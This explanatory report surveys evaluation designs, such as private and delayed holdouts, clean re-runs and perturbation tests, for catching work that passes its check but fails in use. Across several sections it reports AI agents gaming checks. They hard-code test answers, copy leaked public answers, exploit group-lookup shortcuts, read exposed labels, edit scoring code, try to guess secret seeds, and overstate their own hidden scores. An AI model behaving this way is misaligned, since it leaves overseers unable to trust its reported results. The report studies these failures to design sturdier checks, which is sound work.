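# Evaluation designs that detect fragile completion in empirical and physical tasks

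## How finished work can pass its check and still fail

Fragile completion is finished work that passes its stated check but fails later, under slightly different conditions, or as soon as someone uses it. The problem arises in machine-learning research, laboratory science, data preparation, robotics and engineering, wherever a grader has to decide from a single look whether a task is done. Evaluators use various checks to detect such work, from hidden test cases to shaking a stacked object, and these differ considerably in what they catch and the resources they require.

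In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far forward as it could within 300 time steps. The robot learned to hop, then throw itself forward near the end of its time, which the researchers call a "photo finish". The extra distance counted in full, although the robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

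The research case concerns methods that improve an AI system without retraining it, by rewriting its instructions and notes and keeping the versions that score higher. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) audited the largest gains reported for such methods on twelve benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Much of the gain came from grading quirks, such as a grader that credited only one answer format. Adding one sentence to the original instructions recovered a median of 90% of the reported gain. When the researchers repaired the evaluations, for instance by grading answers on their meaning, and rescored the same work, the median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8.

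In both cases the agent (the AI system or person that does the task and submits the result) produced something that satisfied the check without serving the task's purpose. The features that satisfied the check, the robot's final lunge and the preferred answer format, are the result's cosmetic success. A false pass is a fragile result that a check accepts, so a result that is a false pass on one check may well fail another.

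AI researchers often use a related term, specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside. It flipped the red block over instead. The flipped block might stay in place for a year, but the result would still fail when someone needed a stack, so "fragile" does not only mean short-lived. Fragile completion also includes work that involves no gaming, such as an honest experiment that came out well by luck.

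### Why a single check at a deadline invites fragile work

An agent scored only on the state of its work at one moment gains nothing if that state lasts. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, an agent with a time limit T tries to maximise the sum of its rewards up to step T. Nothing that happens after step T counts towards that sum. Pardo and colleagues write that the agent's objective "does not go beyond the time limit".

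Their smallest example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. If the episode ends after T steps, the best plan is to wait for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one, for a total of 1. If the episode runs n steps longer, the same plan totals 1 − n, which is zero after one extra step and −9 after ten. The agent's reasoning was correct for the T-step episode it was given.

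Changing what the score covers changes the behaviour. When the researchers had the learning method add an estimate of the rewards still to come after the cut-off, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The trouble therefore came from ignoring rewards after the cut-off, not from the short episodes themselves.

Outside such toy settings, making a result last also usually takes work, such as testing odd inputs, documenting a procedure, or letting glue dry. If the only check is at the deadline, this work earns no credit and takes time away from whatever the check does measure.

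Work can pass its check and still fail without any intent to deceive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from programs that have no intentions and only make random variations on a design and breed from the best scorers. In one case from the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and reached high speeds by falling over. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before the measurement began.

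A result can reach the grader without any agent having made it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) scanned the logs of 58 failed runs by a team of cooperating AI agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then returned a final answer that no agent had produced. Grading the answers caught these failures, but a check only for whether an answer had arrived would have passed all 26 runs.

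Current AI systems also game their checks in ways that look deliberate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes models that write the expected test answers straight into their code or tamper with the tests. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the scoring in about 80% of its attempts at one set of programming tasks. Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models do this more often. The agent's motive matters less to the design of a check than one might expect, because a hard-coded answer fails on new inputs whether the agent meant to cheat or just found that it worked. Motive matters more when the agent can find out how the check works and prepare for it.

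### Five ways a result can be fragile

**It fits only the visible cases.** Visible cases are the examples, tests or data that the agent can use while working. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that, depending on the method, between 5.6% and 18.8% of AI-written programs that passed every visible test of function and security failed further tests that the model had not seen. One program for validating web addresses passed every visible test, then failed on addresses with many nested subdomains. More rounds of revision would not have helped, because the model had no failing test to respond to. In engineering, *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found an average drop of 18 points between provided and hidden cases. Rogero cites an older medical example, in which image classifiers trained to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise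 scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Evaluators can check for this problem with a private holdout, which is a set of test cases that the agent can neither see nor query, or a delayed holdout, which is made of outcomes that do not yet exist when the agent hands in its work.

**It depends on leftover files or cached results.** Programmers often see a script that works on its author's machine only because an old file is still in the folder. Lehman and colleagues report a related case from automatic program repair, where the system scored each candidate program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many broken candidates had perfect scores. One of them had deleted the answer files, and without those files the scoring function gave every candidate full marks. The other candidates got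 their scores only because of what that program had done to the machine's files. A clean re-run checks for this by running the submitted code again in a fresh environment and grading only what that run produces.

**A result can pass through luck or a wrong procedure.** Among the candidate rewrites that Zeng and colleagues studied, comparing two candidates on a single trial picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss, because an AI system performs differently on each attempt. A method that keeps the top scorer in every round therefore favors lucky results, and its recorded score rises while the work does not improve. Of the candidates accepted on one trial as better than the starting version, an estimated 62% were worse, with a margin of error of about 43 percentage points either way.

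A wrong procedure can be just as hard to see in the result. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that act on behalf of patients, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those broke at least one rule. Among the 254, 164 lacked a necessary permission, 126 acted or sent a message without evidence, and 88 did something prohibited, with some runs counted more than once. The share of apparently complete runs that broke a rule rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest. Replication, which tests the same claim again with new data or new physical samples, checks for luck. It can also expose a wrong procedure if the procedure fails the second time, but a missing permission shows up only in the record of what the agent did.

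**The finished work may be a physical state that holds only for an instant, or only while something supports it.** Robotics benchmarks can reward a momentary state. In the cube-passing task used in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (Wang, 2026), the reward peaks when the second gripper touches the cube, before the handover is complete. Evaluators can detect momentary success by requiring a dwell time, a period for which the goal condition must hold without interruption. A dwell time doesn't detect hidden support, because a propped-up object can stand for as long as the prop does. To detect that, evaluators remove the prop or use a perturbation test, a deliberate push, shake, load or change of conditions applied to the finished result. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that a human evaluator thought it was grasping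 the ball. The hand could have held that pose through any dwell time, but moving it would have immediately shown that it wasn't holding the ball.

**Data can mislead its users even when every entry is correct.** In another experiment from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, researchers tried to evolve neural networks that could learn, within a lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. They shuffled the objects' edibility in each generation so that no network could inherit the answer. But they presented food and poison in strict alternation, and the best networks simply reversed whatever their last reward had been, ignoring the objects almost entirely. Checking the data for missing values or wrong labels would not have revealed this fault, which became visible only when someone trained networks on the data and looked at what they had learned. A downstream-use check applies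 this idea by judging data by how well a later task works when it uses that data.

### How many fragile results a check lets through

Even a fairly good check misses some fragile work. Suppose that agents hand in 200 submissions, of which 60 are fragile and 140 are sound, and that a check flags 70% of the fragile ones and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. It stops 42 fragile submissions and 7 sound ones. It accepts the other 151, of which 133 are sound and 18 are fragile, so 12% of the accepted submissions are false passes.

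The 30% chance that a fragile submission is accepted is easy to confuse with the 12% chance that an accepted submission is fragile. The first is a property of the check, but the second depends just as much on what the agents submit. If 120 of the 200 submissions had been fragile, the same check would have accepted 36 fragile and 76 sound ones, so 32% of the accepted work would have been fragile. With only 10 fragile submissions, the figure would be under 2%. The same check can therefore work well on careful submissions and badly once agents start producing more fragile work.

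The obvious remedy is to add a second check and accept only submissions that pass both. If the second check has the same error rates as the first but its errors are independent, it misses 30% of the remaining 18 fragile submissions, or about 5. If it misses the same fragile submissions as the first, all 18 pass again. In that case, if its false alarms fall on different sound submissions, it also rejects about 7 more of those, and the fragile share of the accepted work rises slightly, to 12.5%.

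Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program and a voting routine takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that the gain in reliability depends on the assumption that independently developed programs will also fail independently.

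Researchers have measured how far AI judges are from being independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, using items that had each been labelled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with an average error correlation of φ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten, which made the panel equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges.

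Correlations of that size matter in the worked example. If ρ is the correlation between the two checks' results on the fragile submissions, the number that pass both is 60 × (0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7), or 5.4 + 12.6ρ. The table uses the two measured values for ρ and assumes that false alarms on sound work are independent. The measured values come from AI judges reading text, so they are only illustrative for other kinds of check.

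| Second check | Fragile accepted | Sound accepted | Fragile share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 133 | 12% |
| Same blind spot (ρ = 1) | 18 | 126 | 12.5% |
| ρ = 0.39 | 10 | 126 | 8% |
| ρ = 0.21 | 8 | 126 | 6% |
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 5 | 126 | 4% |

Some pairs of checks catch more than independent checks would. The same calculation applies when a patient takes two medical tests, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that a pair of tests catches more disease when their results on sick patients are negatively correlated, so that one tends to pick up what the other misses. In the example, a second check that still flagged only 42 of the 60 fragile submissions could leave none undetected if those 42 included the 18 that the first check missed. Another batch of hidden tests by the same author will probably omit much of what the first batch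 omitted. A clean re-run is more likely to find something new, because a missing file can make a submission fail even if it would have passed any number of test cases on the machine where the agent built it.

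## Private test cases the agent cannot see or query

How much an evaluator can trust a score on private test cases depends on what the agent has been able to learn about them and how they differ from the visible cases.

### How the check works

The evaluator first splits the cases, giving some to the agent as examples or practice tests and keeping the rest on a machine the agent cannot reach. The split has to come before the work starts, because an evaluator who picks hidden cases after seeing a submission can make it look good or bad. When the agent hands in its work, the evaluator freezes it by copying only the required files. A separate machine with no network connection then runs those files on the hidden cases, using a copy of the checking code that the agent has never touched. The evaluator can also score the same frozen files on the visible cases with the same rule, then subtract the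 hidden score from the visible score to get the deployment gap.

Cole and colleagues use a strict version of this design for one task in OWE-Bench, in which the agent trains a small language model to solve chess puzzles. The agent trains the model through a service that stores every version of it. Once the agent has chosen a version, the service records digital fingerprints of its files, and the training machine shuts down. Another machine checks the fingerprints and tests the model on 1,000 private puzzles. The agent never handles the final model's files, so it can't swap in a different model.

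A hidden test can crash for a trivial reason, such as a missing software package. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) turns 1,000 published papers into research tasks with visible and hidden tests, and puts the hidden test on the machine only after freezing the agent's method. If the test crashes, the agent gets five turns to repair the software environment while its method stays locked. If that fails, it gets three more turns in which it may edit the method, and the run is flagged in the record. The hidden data and scoring code stay locked throughout.

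### How far a hidden score can be from the truth

Suppose that the hidden cases are a random sample of the cases that the work will meet in use, and that the work scores between 0 and 1 on each. Its average hidden score then differs from its true average only through the luck of the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits that luck. For n hidden cases and any margin ε,

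P(|hidden score − true score| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the accepted risk of error, and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin ε is about 0.043, or 4.3 points on a 100-point scale.

Now suppose the evaluator scores k submissions on the same cases and wants all k scores to be within the margin. The chance that at least one is outside it is at most k times the chance for a single submission, so the margin becomes √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n). For 1,000 submissions and 1,000 cases, this is about 7.3 points, only 3 points more than for a single submission, because the margin depends on k only through its logarithm.

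The number of cases matters much more. Narrowing the margin for a single submission from 4.3 points to 1 would take about 18,400 cases. Another OWE-Bench task, on designing concrete buildings, has ten hidden buildings, and the formula gives a margin of 43 points, which is too wide to be useful. Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, and real errors are usually smaller, but a hidden score from a handful of cases is still weak evidence about any one submission. The inequality also doesn't cover luck in the work itself, such as a lucky random seed during training. Detecting that takes a second run.

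### Why repeated feedback wears out hidden cases

The 7.3-point margin holds only if all 1,000 submissions were fixed before anyone saw a score. An agent that learns each score before making its next submission can produce a much larger error. Suppose the hidden set consists of 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so no method can get more than 50% right on new questions. The agent submits 1,000 sheets of random answers and learns the score of each. About half score slightly above 50% by luck. The agent keeps those, reverses every answer on the others so that they also score above 50%, and then submits the majority answer to each question. Each score gives the agent very little information about the answers, but the majority vote combines the information from all of them. The final sheet scores about 79% on the hidden questions and 50% on new ones, an error of 29 points.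 Even 100 random sheets are enough to reach about 60% on the hidden questions.

In 2015, Blum and Hardt described an attack of this kind and a leaderboard that resists it, called the Ladder. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so most of the random sheets would return no information. Blum and Hardt proved that with k submissions and n test cases, the error in the best score shown is at most proportional to (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), even when participants adapt to every score they see. The number of submissions again enters only through a logarithm, but the cube root makes the guarantee weak for small test sets. With 1,000 submissions, the expression is 0.24 for 1,000 cases and still about 0.06 for 100,000 cases, before multiplying by a constant.

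Dwork and colleagues published a more general method in the same year, the reusable holdout. When an analyst asks a question about the data, such as how accurate a model is, the method computes the answer on both the visible and the hidden data. If the two answers roughly agree, it returns the visible one, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the hidden data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden answer with random noise added, which uses up part of a limited budget. In one experiment, nothing in the data predicted the label. When an analyst repeatedly consulted an ordinary holdout to choose variables, the resulting model scored more than 63% on that holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

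In practice, repeated feedback has often done less harm than the theory allows. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, typically scores entries on one set of hidden cases while a competition runs and decides the final ranking on another set that it uses only once. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores across more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The entrants were mostly people trying to build good models under a limit on daily entries, so the finding doesn't justify the same confidence in agents that can submit thousands of times and optimize only for the score.

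*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites one benchmark whose developers caught agents reconstructing hidden targets from feedback. The safest policy is to return no score until the work is final. Even then, evaluators can make a holdout less reliable by using it to choose between submissions. Cole and colleagues took the building-design attempt with the best hidden score from each set of eight and tested these attempts on 16 new buildings. The selected attempts scored about 3 points lower on the new buildings than the attempts with the best visible scores, presumably because a winning hidden score is partly luck.

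### How far scores fall in engineering work

OWE-Bench, which the company Mercor released in November 2026, measures the deployment gap across many kinds of engineering. An agent has between 4 and 18 hours for each of the 26 tasks, which include speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and locating a series of earthquakes. Fourteen AI models made eight attempts at each task, for a total of 2,912. Scores run from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best achievable result.

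Cole and colleagues could compare visible and hidden scores on 21 of the tasks. The average submission scored about 43 on the visible cases and 26 on the hidden ones. The gap was 17.6 points (95% interval 16.0 to 19.3), or about two-fifths of the visible score. Its size depends heavily on how the hidden cases relate to the visible ones.

| Visible cases compared with hidden cases | Tasks | Mean gap (points) | Range across tasks |
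|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way | 9 | 10.6 | 0.0 to 54.3 |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 | 10.3 to 34.9 |
| Different by design | 8 | 23.8 | −2.6 to 69.9 |

Two tasks account for much of the last row. In one, agents must develop a way to detect faulty bearings from their vibrations, and the hidden cases come from machines that the agent has no data on. Every submission scored perfectly on the visible data and, on average, 67 points lower on the new machines. In the other, agents must fill in the parts of satellite images that clouds obscure, and the hidden cases come from new regions. Without these two tasks, the mean for the row falls to 9.0 points and the overall gap to 12.3.

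The gap can be large even when both sets are drawn in the same way. It was at most 3.1 points on five of the nine tasks in the first row, including the chess task, but 54 points on a task that asks for a short script to reproduce a long series of database changes. Software tasks usually give no credit for a program's speed or size unless its results are correct, so wrong results on the hidden workloads can mean a score of zero. Of 896 attempts at software tasks, 134 (about one in seven) passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

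One such failure occurred in a computer-aided design task, which was to write a program that turns flat engineering drawings into three-dimensional parts. The best attempt by Google's Gemini 4 Argon exactly rebuilt both example parts shown in the paper, scoring 1.00 on each. On a hidden flange, a type of part included in the examples, it made the outline too large and cut back the top edge, scoring 0.14. On a hidden bracket, it put a short, straight block where a leaning upright should have been, scoring 0.00. Argon's 35-point gap between visible and hidden cases was the largest of any model. It would have ranked fifth of the fourteen models on visible cases but came eighth on hidden ones.

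A gap between visible and hidden scores doesn't prove that an agent overfitted, since the hidden cases might be harder. Cole and colleagues found that difficulty explained only part of the drop on the building task. They scored the best-known designs on both sets, and the agents' gap was about 11 points larger than the gap for those designs. About half of that excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

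Visible scores were still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the attempt with the best visible score out of eight raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from a perfect choice. Visible scores can therefore help an agent choose the better of its versions even when they are a badly wrong estimate of that version's quality.

### Agents do not see the drop coming

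Cole and colleagues gave each model the log of its own run and asked it to forecast the hidden score. All fourteen models were too optimistic, by 21 points on average, and Argon had the largest error, at 40 points. Their 80% confidence intervals contained the true score only 55% of the time. The models expected a gap of only 5.5 points between visible and hidden scores. On the bearing and satellite tasks, where the instructions made the change of conditions clear, they expected a gap of 15 to 18 points, but the real gap was about four times as large.

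Telling agents to check their work more carefully made no detectable difference to their hidden scores. The researchers took 192 finished submissions for two tasks and gave a new run of the same model one more hour on each. One version of the instructions asked only for improvement. The other told the agent to compare every change with the existing submission on the visible cases, to hold some of those cases back where it could, and to resubmit the original if no change proved better. Agents followed this advice, resubmitting the original unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the first version. Hidden scores under the two versions differed by 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 points worse to 1.7 points better for the agents told to check.

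The extra checks failed because they used the same cases that had misled the agents before. Across both versions, 92 runs ended with a lower hidden score than they started with, and in 80 of these the visible score held steady or rose. In another experiment, the researchers disabled the self-checks in programs that GPT-6.1 Sol had written for two of the design tasks. Hidden scores fell by 26 points and visible scores by 47, so the checks had improved the programs, but much more on the visible parts.

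### When a shortcut is within reach

In most of OWE-Bench, agents fell short on hidden cases while trying to do the task. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied what happens when agents can raise the visible score without doing the task. They put the correct answers to a public test set in the agent's workspace and had a simulated user repeatedly ask for a higher score on that set. In a pilot on census data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each made five attempts. All ten attempts used the public answers and reached a public score of 100%, while accuracy on 200 private cases stayed near 81%.

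The main study covered 34 tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions and 13 agents. Agents exploited the public answers in 403 of the 1,326 runs, including at least one run of every task. They usually copied the answers into their predictions or trained their models on them. Agents that did better on the private cases also exploited the answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Stronger demands from the user moved the first exploit from round 20 to round 4, on average.

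Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, put the temptation in the data itself. In one of their three tasks, the agent predicts a number y for each record from a list of features x. Records come in groups, such as several records from one device, and each group has its own offset b:

y = β·x + b + noise.

A model fitted without shortcuts can learn the weights β, but nothing in the features predicts the offset b. However, records from the same group have nearly identical features, and the same groups appear in both the training data and the public test. An agent can skip the modelling, look up the group's training records and use their average y, which already includes the offset. The hidden test contains only new groups, so the lookup fails there. In the second task, near-duplicate records allow a similar shortcut. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent would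 report that there is nothing to learn.

Two AI judges judged that seven agents took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. These agents were built on older models than the leaders in OWE-Bench. The shortcut rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was 82.5% on the task with groups and 16.3% on the task with nothing to learn. On the two tasks that measure prediction error, the median gap between public and hidden error was 1.005 in runs marked as shortcuts and 0.012 in the others. The judges saw the hidden scores when they decided, so this comparison is not an independent test of their decisions.

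Warnings had very different effects in the two studies. In Chen and colleagues' tests of different wordings, an explicit instruction not to exploit the public answers cut exploitation from 100% to 8.3%. Prasad and colleagues warned their agents about leaked data, duplicates and overlapping groups, and the rate fell by only 6.2 points, possibly because copying an answer file is an obvious breach, whereas averaging the records in a group looks like ordinary modelling. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, since six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had marked. A warning may be worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but it doesn't replace the hidden test.

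### Why some benchmarks find little or no gap

Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, found no drop in mean score from public to hidden cases. His benchmark has 41 types of problem from electric power engineering, such as calculating fault currents or scheduling generators. Three agents each solved one public and one hidden case of every type. Codex averaged 97.3 out of 100 on public cases and 99.5 on hidden ones, Cursor averaged 97.3 and 100, and OpenCode averaged 95.1 and 97.3.

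This result is weaker evidence against a deployment gap than it seems. With 41 cases in each set, one case is worth 2.4 points, so each difference amounts to about one problem. The scores are also so close to the maximum that they left little room for a gap. More importantly, the agents read each hidden case and worked out a new answer to it. In OWE-Bench, by contrast, most agents handed in a program or a design, which was then tested on cases the agent never saw. Trashchenkov's comparison can reveal an agent that has memorised the public answers, but it barely tests whether finished work transfers to new conditions.

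The research tasks built by Lu and colleagues are closer to OWE-Bench, because the agent submits a method that is then run on hidden tests. They ran a range of models on ten of these tasks. When agents started from the original paper's method, 8% of runs improved on it in the visible tests but did worse than it in the hidden ones. When agents had to design a method from scratch, the figure was 5%. These figures are low partly because the measure is narrower, counting a run only if a gain on the visible tests becomes a loss on the hidden ones. A method that gained 20 points on the visible tests and 2 on the hidden ones would not count, though it would add 18 points to a deployment gap. Lu and colleagues also had the hidden tests built to match the visible ones in difficulty, which removes one common source of a gap.

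### What hidden cases miss

A small gap can mean that the work is sound, or that the hidden cases contain the same shortcut as the visible ones. If Prasad and colleagues had split their records at random, the same groups would have appeared in the hidden test, so the lookup would have worked there too and the gap would have been close to zero. Likewise, the pneumonia classifiers that had learned to recognise hospitals would have passed a hidden test on scans from the same hospitals. Evaluators usually address this by keeping all records from a given person, device or hospital on one side of the split and removing near-duplicates across it, but this works only for shortcuts they have thought of.

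Hidden cases will not reveal a flaw in the code that checks them. In one of Trashchenkov's hidden cases, all three agents correctly located a fault on the same section of a network, but the checker marked them wrong. The checker and the solver that supplied the reference answers both used a function that misidentified which sensors along the line should have detected the fault, so the benchmark's own tests had passed. Trashchenkov now recommends treating any problem that every agent fails in the same way as a possible error in the benchmark. A similar error in the checker could equally accept bad work, and then no failure would prompt anyone to look for it.

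Test labels that are meant to be hidden sometimes sit in a folder that the agent's programs can read, and the scoring code may be a file that the agent can edit. Fixing both problems requires denying the agent access to the labels while it works and computing the score outside its workspace with an untouched copy of the code. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested these defences separately and together against scripted attacks. Each defence alone blocked one route and left the other completely open, while the combination blocked both. The experiments used small models and did not cover attempts to break out of the workspace.

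Such leaks appear to be common in some benchmarks. Shao and colleagues audited the records of 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks, looking for exposed answers, readable files and similar leaks. In one science benchmark, they found evidence of exposure and exploitation in 67% of runs. They count a score as misleading only if the agent used the leak and received credit for the result, because an agent may find an exposed file without using it. An audit therefore needs the full record of the agent's actions as well as its final score.

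OWE-Bench shows that careful isolation can work. Its reviewers found attempts to game the grading in 38 of the 2,912 runs, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. One model tried and failed to guess the secret random numbers used to generate the hidden cases. When the program that generates the cases is public, their secrecy depends entirely on how hard those numbers are to guess.

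Finally, hidden cases cannot reveal a failure that occurs only under conditions none of them include. If a program fails once in every 1,000 uses, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 randomly chosen hidden cases will contain no failure. Adding more cases would help catch such a rare failure, but it would not help with conditions that the source of the cases leaves out. The aircraft task in OWE-Bench tests each design in 34 simulated flights with varied wind and build conditions, and a design with a weakness that the simulator doesn't model would pass all of them. Testing under conditions that don't exist yet when the work is handed in requires a delayed holdout.

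### What hidden cases cost

Good hidden cases take a lot of skilled work. The OWE-Bench tasks came from specialists with an advanced degree, at least ten years of experience, or both. Three people had to approve each task, and test agents tried to cheat on it before it was accepted. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, and 26 of them made it into the benchmark. Running the agents is also expensive. The 2,912 attempts cost about $216,000 in model charges at list prices, not counting hardware. Measuring the gap between visible and hidden scores also means grading everything twice. For one task, scoring the visible cases would have taken about an hour and a half per submission on a high-end processor, so Cole and colleagues left it out.

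Isolation has the smaller drawback of increasing running time. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiments, scoring with protected code raised the median running time by 25% to 31% when agents were editing files, though full protection added only about 2% when they changed nothing.

Secrecy makes results harder for outsiders to check. An agent's answer to a hidden case, or the grader's comments on it, can reveal the solution, so Trashchenkov publishes only summary scores for hidden cases. Cole and colleagues released their tasks and run records, with a marker in every file so that AI developers can filter them out of training data. Outsiders can examine this evidence, but the tasks' value for testing future models depends on developers filtering them out.

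Test cases need replacing once they have leaked or been used to guide too many decisions. Trashchenkov's benchmark replaces them easily with a program that uses a secret seed to generate new numbers for each type of problem. Disclosing the seed makes that batch unusable as a private test, so the next round needs a new seed. In a trial, the program produced 328 solvable variants, eight for each of 41 types, and all eight were different for 40 of the types. But new numbers will not reveal an agent's weakness on types of problem the benchmark lacks.

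Lu and colleagues automated more of the work by having AI agents build whole tasks from papers, including the hidden tests, with no human review. The median task used less than half an hour of GPU time and 28 million input tokens. In 37% of the tasks, a later agent found a fault serious enough to send the work back to an earlier stage. All 1,000 released tasks passed a final check by an agent that had not helped build them. However, that agent may share blind spots with the builders and with the agents the tasks are meant to test.

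## Outcomes that arrive after the deadline

Nobody can leak the outcomes in a delayed holdout before the deadline, and no model can have memorised them. The design depends mainly on a reliable record of when the work came in, rather than on the locked files and careful staff that a private holdout needs. Once the outcomes are known, the evaluator can publish everything and outsiders can recompute the scores. However, the evaluator has to wait for the outcomes and keep finding new ones, because later models may have read about the old ones.

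### How the check works

Before the work starts, the evaluator writes down what the agent must predict, which source will settle the answer and when, how the scoring works, and what happens if no answer arrives. The evaluator time-stamps each submission and doesn't count late ones. If the agent submits a program instead of a list of predictions, the evaluator freezes it and runs it on new inputs as they arrive. On the settlement date, the evaluator scores the submission and a simple baseline, such as "no change from last month", on the same outcomes.

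For yes-or-no events, a common scoring rule is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is smallest when p = q, so an agent does best on average by reporting its honest estimate. The second term depends only on the event, so even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will average 0.25 on coin flips and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Raw scores on different questions are therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better, so the baseline has to be scored on the same outcomes.

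### Blind prediction of protein structures

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and finding a shape by experiment can take months. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) competition has tested how well researchers can predict these shapes every two years since 1994. In the 2026 round, laboratories told the organisers about structures they were about to solve or publish, and the organisers released only the amino acid sequences (CASP, 2026). Over 100 research centres submitted predictions, each before a closing time posted on CASP's *Target List*. Independent assessors then compared the predictions with the experimental structures. Assessors may not compete in the parts they judge, and they don't know whose predictions they are scoring, according to *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking*.

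Many CASP structures are solved before predictions are submitted, which makes them private holdouts in the strict sense, and they can leak. In the seventh round, the largest contributors solved their structures first, and the public database then withheld them for three weeks, according to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*. Very few leaked, whereas leaks had been a particular problem in the sixth round. An unsolved structure cannot leak, but it may not be solved in time. *Target highlights in CASP13* reports that the 2018 round lost eight of its 75 targets because the structure was late or relevant information came out early. In 2022, organisers cancelled five of 98 targets for lack of a structure, according to *Protein target highlights in CASP15*.

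CASP has confirmed some claims of success and undermined others. In 2020, many predictions for single proteins were about as accurate as experiments, and by 2024 predictors found the overall fold of every target, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. Results from the 2024 round and a later Kaggle competition did not support some researchers' claim that deep learning had solved structure prediction for nucleic acids such as RNA. The new methods were usually no better than older ones, and both failed badly when no similar structure was already known.

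CASP assessors can add scoring measures they consider appropriate, which leaves some room to choose a measure after seeing the predictions. The organisers limit this problem by also applying the previous round's criteria where possible.

### Stock-market patterns before and after publication

Finance researchers have published many company characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do well. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tracked 97 of them after the original studies ended. For most predictors, they simulated buying the fifth of shares ranked highest and betting against the fifth ranked lowest. They compared returns across three periods. The falls in the table come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from the falls in the simple averages.

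| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the study's data end, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The middle period makes it possible to separate two explanations. If researchers found a pattern by chance while searching through enough data, it should vanish in new data, whether or not anyone publishes it. A real pattern caused by mispriced shares should survive in new data and then shrink once traders read about it. If the extra return was fair payment for risk, publication should make no difference. On average, flukes can therefore explain at most the 26% fall before publication. They may explain less, because some traders probably saw early drafts and started trading on them. Publication explains at least the remaining 32 points.

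Other evidence supports the view that traders competed some of the returns away. Trading in the relevant shares rose after publication, and returns fell less where the shares were costly to trade. The fall after publication was still 53% when McLean and Pontiff removed everything that affected all the predictors in a given month, which would include any general rise in market efficiency. Their method works on averages, though, so if a single predictor stops working after publication, its returns alone won't show whether it was a fluke or a real pattern that too many people learned about.

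### Live forecasting by AI systems

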